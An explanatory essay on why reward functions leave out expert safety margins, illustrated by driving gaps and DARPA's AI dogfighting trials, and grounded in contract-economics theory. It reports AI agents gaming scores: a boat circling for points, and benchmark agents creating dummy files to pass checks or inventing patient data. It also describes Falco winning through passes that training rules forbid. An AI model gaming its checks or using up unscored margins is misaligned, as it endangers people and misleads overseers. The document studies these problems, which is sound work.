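# Expert safety margins that scoring leaves out and AI agents use up

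## What is a safety margin, and why does a score miss it?

A safety margin is the distance an expert keeps between normal operation and the point where harm begins. A familiar example is the gap a driver leaves behind the car in front. The British Highway Code, in its chapter *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, sets that gap at two seconds or more on fast roads, at least double that in the wet and up to ten times as much on ice. In slow traffic, drivers should shorten the gap to keep traffic moving, but never so much that they could not stop.

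Only part of the two seconds is margin. At 70 mph a car covers about 31 metres a second, so the gap is roughly 63 metres. Official figures in *stopping distances*, a guide from the British motoring organisation RAC, put the full stopping distance at that speed at 96 metres, with 21 covered before the driver's foot reaches the pedal and 75 during braking. If both cars brake equally hard, the follower needs only the 21 metres and has about 42 to spare. If the car in front hits something and stops dead, she needs all 96, and two seconds is not enough. The point where harm begins therefore depends on the mishap. *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* (Clausen and Cantwell, 2007) uses a three-second rule, which gives a gap of about 94 metres, nearly enough for the worse mishap too.

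Engineers also use a related idea, the safety factor. Hansson (2006) explains in *Safe Design* that a margin adds a fixed amount, such as the minimum distance between two aircraft, while a factor multiplies, as when engineers design a bridge to carry twice its greatest expected load. Both sacrifice some performance to leave room for error.

Now suppose a computer program drives the car. Its developers need a score, a number they use to train, rank or judge it, and journey time is an obvious choice. A reward function is the rule that turns the program's actions and their results into that score. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes it as giving the value of every combination of situation and action. Reinforcement learning trains the program, called an agent, by trial and error, making behaviour that earns more reward more likely. The result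 is a policy, the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation.

If the reward counts only journey time, a policy that follows 0.7 seconds behind the next car scores higher than one that follows two seconds behind, because the car arrives 1.3 seconds earlier. Few people would think that worth the risk, but reinforcement learning favors the higher-scoring policy however small the gain.

The same target is sensible for a human driver. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, point out that people understand such an instruction against a background of "unwritten and unspoken constraints", such as not endangering anyone on the way. Many of these are tacit norms, rules that practitioners follow but have not written down or cannot readily state. The two-second gap is not tacit, since the Highway Code prints it, but the way drivers adjust it may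 be. In the driving-simulator experiment *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026), people spent 28.3% of their time behind cars at gaps under 1.5 seconds, but only 13.2% of their time behind trucks. They may have been following a habit they could not have put into words, or they may just have disliked not seeing past the truck. The figure for cars is also a reason not to idealise human practice, since a gap under 1.5 seconds is well short of the two seconds in the Code.

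### Why people keep margins

Tailgating is a factor in one in eight collisions on the roads run by National Highways, the operator of England's motorways, according to its *Tailgating and how to avoid it*. But most tailgating doesn't end in a collision, so a driver can stay one second behind the next car for years, arrive slightly earlier every time, and conclude from her own record that a wider gap is a waste. That safety margin slows every trip slightly and helps only on the rare trip when something goes wrong, but then it can prevent a collision.

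Some of the harm also falls on the people in the car in front, who did not choose the gap but can be hurt in a collision. They may suffer even without a collision, since National Highways describes tailgating as what drivers find most irritating or intimidating about other road users.

Engineers also add safety margins because their own estimates may be wrong. Hansson lists five sources of failure that safety factors guard against: higher loads than foreseen, worse materials than foreseen, an imperfect theory of how the structure fails, unknown failure mechanisms, and human error. An engineer could in principle include loads and materials in a probability calculation, although data on extreme cases are usually scarce, and two statistical curves that match for ordinary loads can differ widely for extreme ones. The other three sources are harder to include, because a calculation cannot correct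 for the chance that it is itself wrong. Hansson imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing proof that a new ship is practically unsinkable, so that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion per life saved. He thinks a good engineer should fit the lifeboats anyway, since the proof may contain a mistake.

That argument has no natural stopping point, because one can always imagine another mistake. Clausen and Cantwell's practical solution is to stop at a margin that is good enough. They suggest that a two-second rule leaves too little room for people's widely varying reaction times and a four-second rule adds safety that drivers do not need, so they settle on three. They present this as a judgement, and doubt that anybody derived the number by fully weighing probabilities and values.

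Reaction time is a separate reason for a safety margin, and the one most plainly tied to the human body. A car at 70 mph travels 21 metres before its driver brakes, and a machine that reacted faster would shorten that distance. The braking distance after that would stay the same, because the brakes and the road would be the same.

Finally, some margins survive as habits that keep practice safe when a lapse would have no visible consequence. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, studied industrial accidents and found that well-designed systems have several independent defences, so a breach of one has no immediate effect. Nobody notices the breach, and people under pressure to save money or effort wear the defences down. In his account of the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge, staff in different parts of the shipping business had each made local savings without seeing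 what the others were doing. A habit of keeping the margin even on days when it seems pointless works against that drift, but people forget why they have it. Clausen and Cantwell accept that there may be good reasons behind an old safety factor even when the details are lost. Rasmussen had little faith in very wide margins because he expected them to erode unpredictably under pressure, and he preferred to show people where the real boundary lay.

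One margin can serve several of these purposes. The Center for Public Integrity's *Round One* (2020) reports that American fighter pilots in training stay 500 feet apart, which prevents collisions and keeps a pilot out of the debris of an aircraft he has just destroyed. It also reports that an AI pilot came within 100 feet in a simulated dogfight. Quicker reactions might reduce the risk of collision, but they would do much less to protect against debris. Anyone arguing that a machine can do without a margin has to address every reason for it, and the known reasons for an old margin may be incomplete.

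### Four ways a margin drops out of the score

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a reward function to an employment contract. Lawyers and economists accepted long ago that contracts cannot cover every contingency, because people cannot foresee everything, drafting is expensive, and courts cannot verify some of what matters. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield expect even a careful designer's reward function to have gaps for similar reasons. A reward function can leave out safety margins in at least four ways.

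The simulator may not include the harm. Developers usually train agents in simulated worlds, where a crash does no real damage, but these worlds contain only what somebody put there. Anwar and colleagues illustrate this with a cartoon in which two bridges lead to a goal. The lower bridge is shorter, but in the real world a lion occupies it, so the expert takes the upper one. The simulator has no lion, so an agent trained there learns to take the lower bridge. It scores better than the expert, who looks inefficient by score alone, but it would die on its first real crossing.

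The simulator may also include the harm, but too rarely for it to appear in tests. Suppose, for illustration, that following at a 0.7-second gap causes one extra crash in every 100,000 trips. A test of 1,000 trips would have a 99% chance of showing no such crash. A crash-free test of that length supports only the claim that the crash rate is below about three in 1,000, which is 300 times the true rate in this example. A longer test would not necessarily help. Over 100,000 trips, the close-following policy saves 130,000 seconds, or about 36 hours. Unless the reward function's penalty for a crash is equivalent to more than 36 hours of journey time, the shorter gap still scores better with the crash included. If the designer only ends the trip at a crash, the penalty is equivalent to an hour or two, which is far too small to protect the margin, even though the designer never decided to set it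 that low.

A third way a score can miss a safety margin is by leaving out the people who are harmed. A score based on journey time counts the minutes a car saves its own passengers but not the fright it gives the driver in front. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that a designer can reasonably reward a self-driving car for arriving fast without speeding or crashing, but will struggle to reward it for accommodating other drivers. They draw on a finding from contract economics that when a worker has two jobs and the employer can measure only one, strong incentives for that job draw effort away from the other. Schools that pay teachers by test results, for example, get more test preparation and less of the teaching that tests don't capture. It can therefore be right to reward a car's speed less than one could, so that the car doesn't neglect courtesy to other drivers.

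Finally, a score can miss a margin because nobody stated it, since no expert would cross it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use a standard example of a robot that earns reward for carrying boxes across a room. A vase appears in its path after training, and the robot knocks it over because nothing in the reward concerns vases. A human mover paid by the box walks around the vase, even though her contract doesn't mention vases either. She reads an implied term into the contract because she has spent her life among people who would blame her for the breakage. Because human workers supply such terms unasked, their employers get no practice in writing them down. An intensive-care doctor who changes a drug dose in small steps would hardly think to mention that she never makes a sudden jump. When Rasmussen analysed real workplaces, he found that the criteria for good performance were very often implicit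 in local practice and hard to make explicit.

An agent has a reason to use up an unscored margin only when doing so improves something the score counts, as closing the gap shortens journey time. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) proves that when such a trade-off exists, optimisation, if it converges, drives whatever the score leaves out to its minimum.

### Crossing a margin, breaking a conduct rule, cheating the score

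A driving agent that follows the car ahead too closely has lost its room for error, but it has still done its job. It reached the destination sooner, which its developers really wanted, and on most days nobody gets hurt.

Cheating the scoring system is different, because the agent scores well without doing the job. OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing video game, using the game's points as the reward. The boat went round in circles hitting targets that earned points and never finished the race. Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) treats the two terms as synonyms, whereas *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "reward hacking" for what a model learns in training and "specification gaming" for its behaviour once in use.

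One could stretch either term to cover lost margins. *AI Finds A Way* includes cases in which designers left constraints implicit, and an unwritten two-second gap would fit. Lost margins are still worth distinguishing because they need a different repair. Anyone who watches the video of the circling boat can see that something is wrong, and a designer can stop the circling by changing what earns points. Before restoring a following distance, a designer must learn that it existed, how wide it should be, and whether a machine needs all of it, and watching the car arrive safely reveals none of this.

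Conduct rules, such as those against lying to a customer or fixing prices with a competitor, protect other people from mistreatment. Like using up a safety margin, breaking one can raise a score, and experts often leave these rules unstated for the same reason they leave margins unstated. But a lie wrongs the customer at once, even if no accident follows, and the rule against lying has no safe distance to measure. Tailgating both breaks a conduct rule and uses up a safety margin, because it frightens the driver in front and leaves less room to stop.

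Published tests of AI agents tend to mix lost safety margins with cheating the score and breaches of conduct. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) put 12 language models under pressure to meet a performance target, and most of them misbehaved in at least a quarter of runs. The misbehaviour ranged from creating dummy files to pass a validation check, which is cheating the score, to inventing patient data, which is a breach of conduct. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) measured whether agents followed procedure while doing a task. OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded at 98.2% of tasks but had a compliance rate of only 35.2%, so a success score alone would have hidden most of the problem. Not all of that non-compliance is lost safety margin, because a procedure may exist to keep people safe, to keep them honest or just to keep records in order.

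When a test reports the categories separately, an agent can do well in one and badly in another. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) counted breaches of a position limit, which caps how much of an asset a trader may hold and so is a margin in the sense used here. It also counted overpricing, a matter of conduct. Under one of the test's three settings for the agent's intent, GPT-5.4-mini broke the position limit in 92% of the cases in which it acted and overpriced in 7%. Under another setting, it never broke the limit and overpriced in 15%. The two counts come from different market scenarios, so the comparison is rough, but a low rate of one breach clearly did not guarantee a low rate of the other.

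## How did an AI pilot win with shots that training rules forbid?

In August 2020 an AI agent beat an experienced American fighter pilot 5-0 in simulated dogfights, close-range fights in which each side tries to point its gun at the other. The agent won mostly with head-on shots, taken while the two aircraft fly towards each other, and it routinely flew closer to its opponent than the 500 feet that pilots keep in practice combat. American training rules forbid both, but the organisers had left those rules out of the simulation.

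The contest, called the AlphaDogfight Trials, was run by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which develops technology for the US military. It was preparation for Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a larger programme that aims to build pilots' trust in AI. Eight teams, ranging from major defence contractors to a four-person firm, spent less than a year on their agents, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020). Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI's Dogfighting Win Shows Potential for Teaming With Humans* reports that at the first trial, in November 2019, the agents struggled even to fly the aircraft. In *AlphaDogfight Trials*, written for the Johns Hopkins University laboratory that built the simulator, DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) say the first question was whether anyone could teach an algorithm close-range air combat at all.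 Safety rules have little bearing on that question, which may be why the organisers left them out.

### What the contest scored

Each fight was between two simulated F-16s and lasted up to 300 seconds. Instead of firing a gun, an aircraft did damage automatically whenever its opponent was inside a narrow cone extending 3,000 feet ahead of its nose, so the agents never had to learn when to fire. Aviation Week gives the width of the cone as one degree. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2023) gives it as two, probably because it measures from edge to edge and Aviation Week measures from the centre line.

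Pope and colleagues, who built Lockheed Martin's agent, also publish the damage formula. At a distance of d feet, an aircraft in its opponent's cone lost health each second at a rate of

(3,000 − d) / 2,500

as long as d was between 500 and 3,000. A second of fire from 500 feet therefore did five times as much damage as a second from 2,500 feet. Inside 500 feet the gun did nothing, but coming that close carried no penalty either. In the simulator as they describe it, an aircraft could lose only by taking too much damage or by dropping below 1,000 feet, a minimum altitude that pilots call the hard deck. A pass 100 feet from the other aircraft cost nothing.

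The agents also received the exact position, speed and attitude of both aircraft from the simulator, with none of the noise of a real sensor. A human competitor wore a virtual-reality headset and used replica controls, and DeMay and colleagues designed his display to match the information the agent received. He did not feel the forces of hard turns, which if anything helped him.

The training rules would have changed these fights a lot. In practice combat, pilots must stay at least 500 feet apart and may not take a gunshot at an angle above 135 degrees. They measure the angle from the target's tail, so a shot from directly behind is at 0 degrees and a nose-to-nose shot is at 180. The rule therefore bars any shot from within 45 degrees of the target's nose. An attacker in that position is usually flying towards the target, so the speeds of the two aircraft add up. At a closing speed of 1,200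 mph, they cover 500 feet in less than 0.3 seconds.

James Valpiani, then commandant of the US Air Force Test Pilot School, cited dozens of collisions involving F-16s and F/A-18s over the last few decades, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. The 500-foot rule is also meant to keep pilots clear of debris. Nobody gets shot down in training, so the rule can protect against debris only by giving pilots a habit that they take to war.

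### How Heron's agent fought

Heron Systems, a company of about 30 people, built the winning agent, Falco. Falco trained by reinforcement learning for about five weeks, over billions of simulated dogfights. It fought a league of 102 agents, which Heron had given different reward functions and different ways of controlling the aircraft so that Falco would not specialize in beating one style. Janes' *Heron Systems turns focus to small UAVs after DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials win* reports that Heron also reviewed its agent's missions with a subcontractor to find weaknesses.

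Falco usually turned straight towards its opponent, did damage on the way in, and veered off at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. The Center for Public Integrity put Falco's record against other programs at 213 kills and 16 losses. Its aim contributed a lot to that record. Heron's lead developer, Benjamin Bell, told Aviation Week that Falco adjusted its controls about ten times a second, while many rivals seemed to do so 50 times. He said the smoother flying kept the target in the cone during fractions of a second when Lockheed's agent lost it. Both aircraft often damaged each other at once, but Falco did so for slightly longer.

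On the last day Falco met a pilot known only by his call sign, Banger, who had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 and had graduated from the Air Force's weapons instructor course. The War Zone's *AI Claims "Flawless Victory" Going Undefeated In Digital Dogfight With Human Fighter Pilot* (2020) adds that he came from the District of Columbia Air National Guard. The match had five fights, each from a neutral start, and was over in ten minutes. Banger flew much as F-16 pilots learn to fly, and he never got a shot in any of the fights. In the first four, Falco killed him quickly as the two aircraft met.

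In the fifth fight he changed tactics, surviving the early passes by manoeuvring sharply up and down as well as sideways, then taking the fight low, towards the hard deck. This was sensible because, according to Bell, Heron's agents had dropped through the hard deck in almost half of their defensive situations in earlier trials. The contest counted that as a loss, so Heron had made it a priority to eliminate these drops before the final. Falco stayed above 1,000 feet and won again.

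The hard deck is itself a safety margin, since a pilot who stays above it in practice fights has room to recover before reaching the ground. Falco's predecessors were bad at staying above it and lost fights as a result, so Falco learned to do it. Heron had no comparable reason to teach Falco to stay 500 feet away from other aircraft.

### How much did the missing rules matter?

Falco broke no rule, because the contest did not limit the distance between aircraft or the angle of a shot. DARPA's programme manager, Daniel Javorsek, told Aviation Week that both aircraft "were violating routinely" the limits that apply in training. That does not mean Banger had dropped his own standards. When Falco passed 100 feet from him, he was also 100 feet from Falco, even if he had not chosen to be. He also took no shots at a forbidden angle, because he never got a shot.

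Banger thought his training had held him back. He said the limits would not bind him in a real war, but following them in practice builds habits. He might not be comfortable steering to where he could collide with something, or taking a head-on shot, "and the AI would exploit that". If he was right, he kept a safety margin he didn't need in a simulator, where nobody can die, and the AI gained an advantage by ignoring it.

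This is plausible, but it is one pilot's explanation of his own defeat, and it can't be complete. Falco also beat the other seven teams' agents, which had no flight-school habits. Its aim and perfect information must account for a good part of its success. DeMay and colleagues list perfect information among the contest's unrealistic features, and Javorsek specified that the AI had beaten a human "in this limited environment". A second match under the training rules would have helped separate the causes, but DARPA appears not to have published one.

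### Lockheed Martin's agent, which broke off earlier

Heron beat Lockheed Martin 16-4 in the final, which is the closest thing to a comparison because Lockheed's agent was a little less willing to press a head-on attack.

Lockheed's agent had three policies and a fourth, the policy selector, which chose among them ten times a second. One policy tried to get behind the opponent and stay there, in what pilots call the control zone. The other two focused on shooting. The aggressive shooter earned more reward for closer shots, down to about 1,000 feet. The conservative shooter earned the same reward at most ranges, so it learned to hold a scoring position even when each shot did little damage. Neither name refers to safety, and both shooters attacked from all sides, including head-on.

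Before the final, Pope and colleagues ran 100 test fights against each of three opponents. The version they entered beat the conservative shooter flying alone by 62 to 26 and the aggressive shooter by 65 to 16, with the rest drawn. It beat an early version of itself by 64 to 15. In those 300 fights it never lost by dropping through the hard deck, which its reward function penalized heavily.

Caution had some tactical value in these tests. When each flew alone against the most aggressive of Lockheed's combined agents, the conservative shooter won about 28% of its fights and the aggressive shooter won about 19%.

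Heron's agent, Falco, was a harder opponent. In most fights of the final, Lockheed's agent did not survive the first nose-to-nose exchange, though it often left Falco with little health. Lockheed's agent scored 7% more shots than Falco, but from further away, so each did less damage. Pope and colleagues noticed that their agent seemed to stop attacking inside 800 feet and position itself for the next pass, while Falco kept attacking.

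Suppose that two aircraft fly straight at each other at a steady speed, each with the other in its cone from 3,000 feet down to 500. Under the damage formula, the last 300 feet make up 12% of that distance but account for 23% of the damage. An agent that stops shooting at 800 feet would therefore do nearly a quarter less damage than an opponent that keeps shooting.

Pope and colleagues suspect that Lockheed's agent broke off because of a side effect of training. They had given both aircraft ten times the normal health so that fights would last longer and the agent would get more practice at shooting. This may have taught it to value its position in the next exchange over damage in the current one. Their published reward function suggests a more direct cause. The reward for a shot shrank at short range, so that for the policy selector a shot from 800 feet was worth only about 2% of a shot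 from 2,000 feet. But the penalty for being in the opponent's cone stayed at full strength down to well below 800 feet. An agent trained this way has a strong incentive to turn away at about the point where Lockheed's did.

If that is right, Lockheed's agent had something like a safety margin because of how its designers shaped the reward. The designers do not present the fade as a safety measure, and it would not have satisfied the training rules. The agent still took head-on shots, and two aircraft closing at 1,200 mph cover 800 feet in less than half a second, so it probably passed within 500 feet of its opponents quite often. Lockheed's margin also cannot explain the whole 16-4 result, since Falco aimed better too.

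Pope and colleagues report that their agent also beat a weapons-school graduate 5-0 in a separate match. So a program did not have to be as reckless as Falco to beat a human pilot. But their agent won with aggressive shots from head on and from the side, so the match gives little evidence of how an agent would do if it kept to the rules. Pope and colleagues suggest that their agent might make a better wingman than a more aggressive one when survival matters most. Banger said that in a war he would love an autonomous aircraft to take the head-on shot for him.

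### Into the air

ACE continued in simulation, with agents learning to fight in teams. Researchers also flew test pilots in a small jet trainer fitted with sensors, to judge from their physical reactions whether they trusted an AI's decisions, as The War Zone's *AI-Controlled F-16s Are Now Working As A Team In DARPA's Virtual Dogfights* describes. The programme then moved its agents to a real aircraft, the X-62A or VISTA, a heavily modified two-seat F-16. Developers first loaded their agents into it in early December 2022, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). CSIAC's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Agents Successfully Pilot Fighter Jet* (2023) reports 12 flights that month, some for a separate Air Force project. Ryan Hefron, by then ACE's programme manager, said in a statement carried by DefenseScoop that the team had no major problems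 but found some differences from the simulations.

The early simulations also had no rules against overloading the aircraft's structure, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports. ACE's agents consistently beat human pilots in those simulations, Hefron said, but some of the winning turns may have been harder than a real airframe can withstand. The team added structural limits before the live dogfights.

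This omission is similar to leaving out the 500-foot rule, but it is much easier to notice. An overstressed jet may come back visibly damaged, and its instruments record the load, while passing 100 feet from another jet does no damage.

The dogfights took place in September 2023 over Edwards Air Force Base in California, with an AI agent flying the X-62A against a crewed F-16. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) calls them the first of their kind. The team started the AI on defense, later let it attack, and worked up to nose-to-nose engagements. Kohler's official account, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (2024), gives the closest approach as 2,000 feet, at 1,200 mph. Two pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the AI off at any moment but never had to during the dogfights.

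### How the programme handled the rules

To succeed, an agent now had to achieve the aims of the fight while following the norms that human pilots learn. Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024) quotes Valpiani telling reporters that trust in ACE meant "compliance with these well-codified norms". By that standard, Falco's 5-0 win in 2020 would not have counted as a success.

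Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* quotes DARPA's description of the requirements it used to train and test the agents. The safety requirements covered staying within the aircraft's limits and avoiding the ground and other aircraft. A separate list of "ethical requirements" included combat training rules and clear avenues of fire. Engineers retrained the agents daily, changing the software overnight and flying it the next morning. Over 21 flights, they changed more than 100,000 lines of code. An official quoted by AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, said the X-62A's own safety system let the team fly updated agents within hours without raising airworthiness concerns.

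These accounts don't explain how the safety rules were enforced, which is what another developer would most want to know. Engineers can subtract points in training when an agent comes too close, or they can add a separate program that overrides it. Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* reports that the team encoded safety algorithms for the AI pilot, which could mean either method or both. The difference matters because an agent that only loses points for coming too close may still do it when the shot earns enough points.

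DARPA reported that the agents violated no training rules. That is a real achievement given how the simulated agents of 2020 behaved, but DARPA was assessing its own programme. The aircraft also never came closer than 2,000 feet, four times the minimum, so the flights could hardly have tested whether an agent would respect the 500-foot rule when it stood to gain from breaking it. The opponents may not have pushed the agents very hard either. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, lists "non-cooperative adversaries" among the things the X-62A did not yet handle. The safety pilots never intervened, which is better evidence, since a pilot who saw a collision coming would presumably have switched the AI off well before 500 feet.

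It is unknown whether following the training rules made the AI win less often. Hefron and Valpiani would not disclose how many dogfights it won, citing national security. If the agents won as consistently with the rules as they had in simulation without them, Falco's head-on attacks were an unnecessary risk, at least against human pilots. If they won much less often, the 500-foot rule is a large handicap, and commanders will feel some pressure to relax it for machines. Even the secret figures might not show the effect of the rules, because much else changed between the simulator and real flight.

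### What has appeared since

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), from a different project, provides the most detailed public evidence on enforcing limits in the X-62A. It describes flights in September 2024 with a program that monitors the pilot's commands and blends in those of a backup controller when the aircraft nears a limit. The program passed all 14 tests, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to exceed the limits. However, a human was flying, and a reinforcement-learning agent might find weaknesses that a test pilot would not think to look for.

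*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), an earlier simulation study, did pair a filter of this kind with a controller trained by reinforcement learning. In a model of the X-62A, the filter corrected the controller's commands whenever they would have led to a collision or taken the aircraft out of its permitted area. Together the two papers suggest that engineers can impose a minimum distance on an agent from outside, regardless of its reward function. Neither measured how much this would reduce the agent's performance in a dogfight.

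Most of the news in 2026 has concerned sensors and aircraft. D'Urso (2026), in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*, reports that in April agents on the X-62A used a real infrared sensor to intercept live targets 27 times over eight flights. AI-controlled interception therefore no longer requires the perfect information of 2020. Bennet (2026), in an Executive Gov article on the same test campaign, writes that the aircraft follows AI commands within limits that the user sets.

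In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an agent was also flying a standard F-16 fitted with an add-on kit. A pilot can flip a switch to change between human and AI control. Valpiani, by then a DARPA programme manager, said many hard questions remained about how far people could trust combat AI in real war.

By September 2026, mock dogfights between AI-controlled fighters had become routine and DARPA was turning to combat beyond visual range, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*. Aircraft that fire missiles from many miles away will rarely come within 500 feet of each other, so the next tests may provide little evidence of how much keeping that margin disadvantages an AI pilot.

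## Why does training use up a margin that is not scored?

When two aircraft approach with neither at an advantage, Falco will attack "if the agent sees a 51% chance of scoring a kill," Heron's lead developer, Benjamin Bell, said in an interview for Sandboxx News' *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight*. The agent gave equal weight to damaging its opponent and limiting its own risk. In a real war, a pilot who accepted two fights at those odds would have about one chance in four of surviving both.

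### The price of losing

Suppose that a win earns one point, a loss costs w points and turning away earns nothing. If the agent's chance of winning is p, an attack earns p − w(1 − p) points on average. That beats turning away only if

p > w / (1 + w)

Bell's account implies w = 1, so the agent should attack whenever its chance of winning is above 50%. With a larger penalty for losing, the agent would need a higher chance of winning before it attacked.

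| Cost of a loss, in wins | Attack only if the chance of winning is above | Chance of surviving ten fights at exactly those odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 9 | 90% | 35% |
| 99 | 99% | 90% |

A pilot who refuses any fight he is less than 99% sure of winning acts as if a loss were 99 times as bad as a win is good. He and Falco could be doing the same calculation with different penalties for losing. Heron's penalty makes sense in a contest where the loser just starts the next fight, but it is far too low for a crewed aircraft. The formula leaves out the danger of turning away from an oncoming fighter, and the greater that danger is, the worse the odds a sensible pilot should accept.

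Bell told Sandboxx News that Heron could adjust the agent to put more weight on its own safety. Raising w would do that, but it would not necessarily restore the 500-foot distance, because w is only the penalty for being shot down. Collisions need a separate penalty. Suppose w is 1, pressing an attack to within 100 feet adds a one-in-1,000 chance of collision, and the penalty for a collision is 100 times the reward for a win. The closer pass is then worthwhile only if it raises the chance of winning by more than five percentage points. The contest had no penalty for collisions, so any increase in the chance of winning made the closer pass worthwhile.

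Falco's record against other programs suggests what its penalty for losing would mean over a career. It lost 16 of 229 decided fights, or 7%. If every fight carried that risk, it would have about a 48% chance of surviving ten fights and an 11% chance of surviving 30. No air force would accept those odds for its pilots, although a human enemy might have been less dangerous to Falco than the programs were.

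For uncrewed aircraft the same record could be excellent, because Falco scored about 13 kills for each loss. By the formula, fighting at that rate is better than staying at home as long as a loss is less than about 13 times as bad as a win is good. Falco's boldness would become a mistake if somebody put the same policy in an aircraft whose loss mattered more.

### What a clean record can show

Bell also said that trust comes from succeeding at a mission, and that if an agent beats its opponent in every test, people at some point have to accept that it works. Such tests can establish that an agent usually wins, but they are much worse at revealing rare harm.

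If the chance of a collision in each fight is q, the chance of n fights in a row without one is (1 − q) multiplied by itself n times. Statisticians usually treat a value of q as ruled out, at 95% confidence, when it would give a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest value that survives is

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After five clean fights, the length of Falco's match against Banger, the upper limit on the collision rate is 45%. Five clean fights can't rule out that Falco would collide in nearly half its fights, though nobody would guess a rate that high. After 300 clean fights, the limit is about 1%.

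For long runs the formula is close to 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this shortcut to surgeons reporting more than 30 operations with no deaths or complications. A developer would need 30,000 fights without a collision to show that collisions happen in fewer than one fight in 10,000.

That is not feasible with real aircraft. Even if all 21 of ACE's flights in the X-62A were clean, they would be compatible with a violation on up to 13% of flights. The engineers also kept rewriting the agent's software during the tests, and a clean flight by one version is weaker evidence about the next.

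Running 30,000 fights in simulation is easy, and Falco trained on billions, but an agent does not learn to avoid collisions that carry no penalty, however much it practices.

### How pay draws effort away from unmeasured work

Economists have studied the same effect in people. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked why so many employers pay a fixed wage when they could measure and reward at least some of the work. In an example close to a safety margin, a factory pays its workers by the piece and inspects the pieces for quality. The workers may still abuse the shared machines, because the wear doesn't reduce their pay.

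Their simplest proof concerns a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether he finishes on time but not whether he is courteous or attends to detail. The proof makes three main assumptions:

- The builder cares only about his total effort, so an hour spent on detail costs him the same as an hour spent on speed.
- He is willing to do a certain amount of work without any bonus.
- A job done with no attention to detail is worth nothing to the owner.

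On a fixed wage, the builder doesn't mind how he divides his hours, so he is willing to do what the owner prefers. If the owner offers a bonus for finishing on time, each hour spent on detail costs the builder some of that bonus, so he stops attending to detail and the job becomes worthless. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even though punctuality is valuable and easy to measure.

Real tasks seldom compete so completely. If risk is left aside, Holmstrom and Milgrom's more general formula for the best bonus on the measured task is

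bonus = B₁ − B₂ × k

Here B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the same for the unmeasured task. k is how much unmeasured effort the worker drops for each unit of measured effort he adds. If B₁ is 1 and B₂ is 2, the best bonus is 1 when the tasks don't affect each other (k = 0), and zero when each added unit of measured effort takes away half a unit of unmeasured effort (k = ½).

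But k can also be negative. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) defines tasks as complements when effort on one makes effort on the other easier, and as substitutes when it makes it harder. If each unit of measured effort adds half a unit of unmeasured effort, a strong incentive on the measured task also helps the unmeasured one, and the best bonus in the example rises to 2.

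A developer of AI agents can't copy the fixed wage. The builder does some good work without a bonus because he doesn't mind working, up to a point, and will follow the owner's wishes. An agent that learns only from reward lacks this willingness, and it would learn nothing if every action earned the same reward. But employers can also forbid whatever competes with the unmeasured task. Holmstrom and Milgrom predict that a firm will restrict personal business during working hours more tightly for a bureaucrat on a fixed wage than for a salesperson on commission. The 500-foot rule similarly forbids the close pass instead of rewarding caution.

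Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this theory to AI. They treat an agent's behaviour as driven partly by its evaluation and partly by what its designer values, with λ, between 0 and 1, as the share due to evaluation. If two qualities are equally valuable, and the benefit of each grows as the square root of the effort spent on it, the ideal is to split effort equally. But if the evaluation measures only one of them, an agent with λ at 0.5 puts 80% of its effort into that one, and an agent with λ at 0.9 puts in 99%. Falco learned from its reward alone, so its λ was presumably close to 1. A language model that has absorbed professional norms from human writing may start with a lower λ.

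They call the distortion inevitable under any training method whenever an evaluation leaves out some of the qualities that matter. That is too strong a claim about safety margins, because their model gives the agent a fixed budget of effort, so any effort spent on one quality must be taken from another. They accept that the shortfall shrinks when effort on a measured quality also improves an unmeasured one, but argue that some of it usually remains.

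### Why a margin can shrink to nothing

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* reaches a starker result by following optimisation to its end. Its model describes the world as a list of attributes, all of which people value. Limited resources keep them from all being high at once, and none can fall below its own minimum. The agent's score counts only some of the attributes.

Suppose a driving agent scored only on journey time has settled on a gap of one second behind the car ahead. If it shortens the gap by a tenth of a second, it arrives a tenth of a second earlier and its score improves, so one second was not the best gap. The same reasoning applies at 0.9 seconds and at 0.8, so the agent can settle only where the gap can't shrink any further.

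This requires that the score always improve when a scored attribute does, that the agent always be able to exchange a little of the omitted attribute for some of the scored one, and that the agent continue until the score can't improve further. The proof holds even if the omitted attribute is important and the gain is small.

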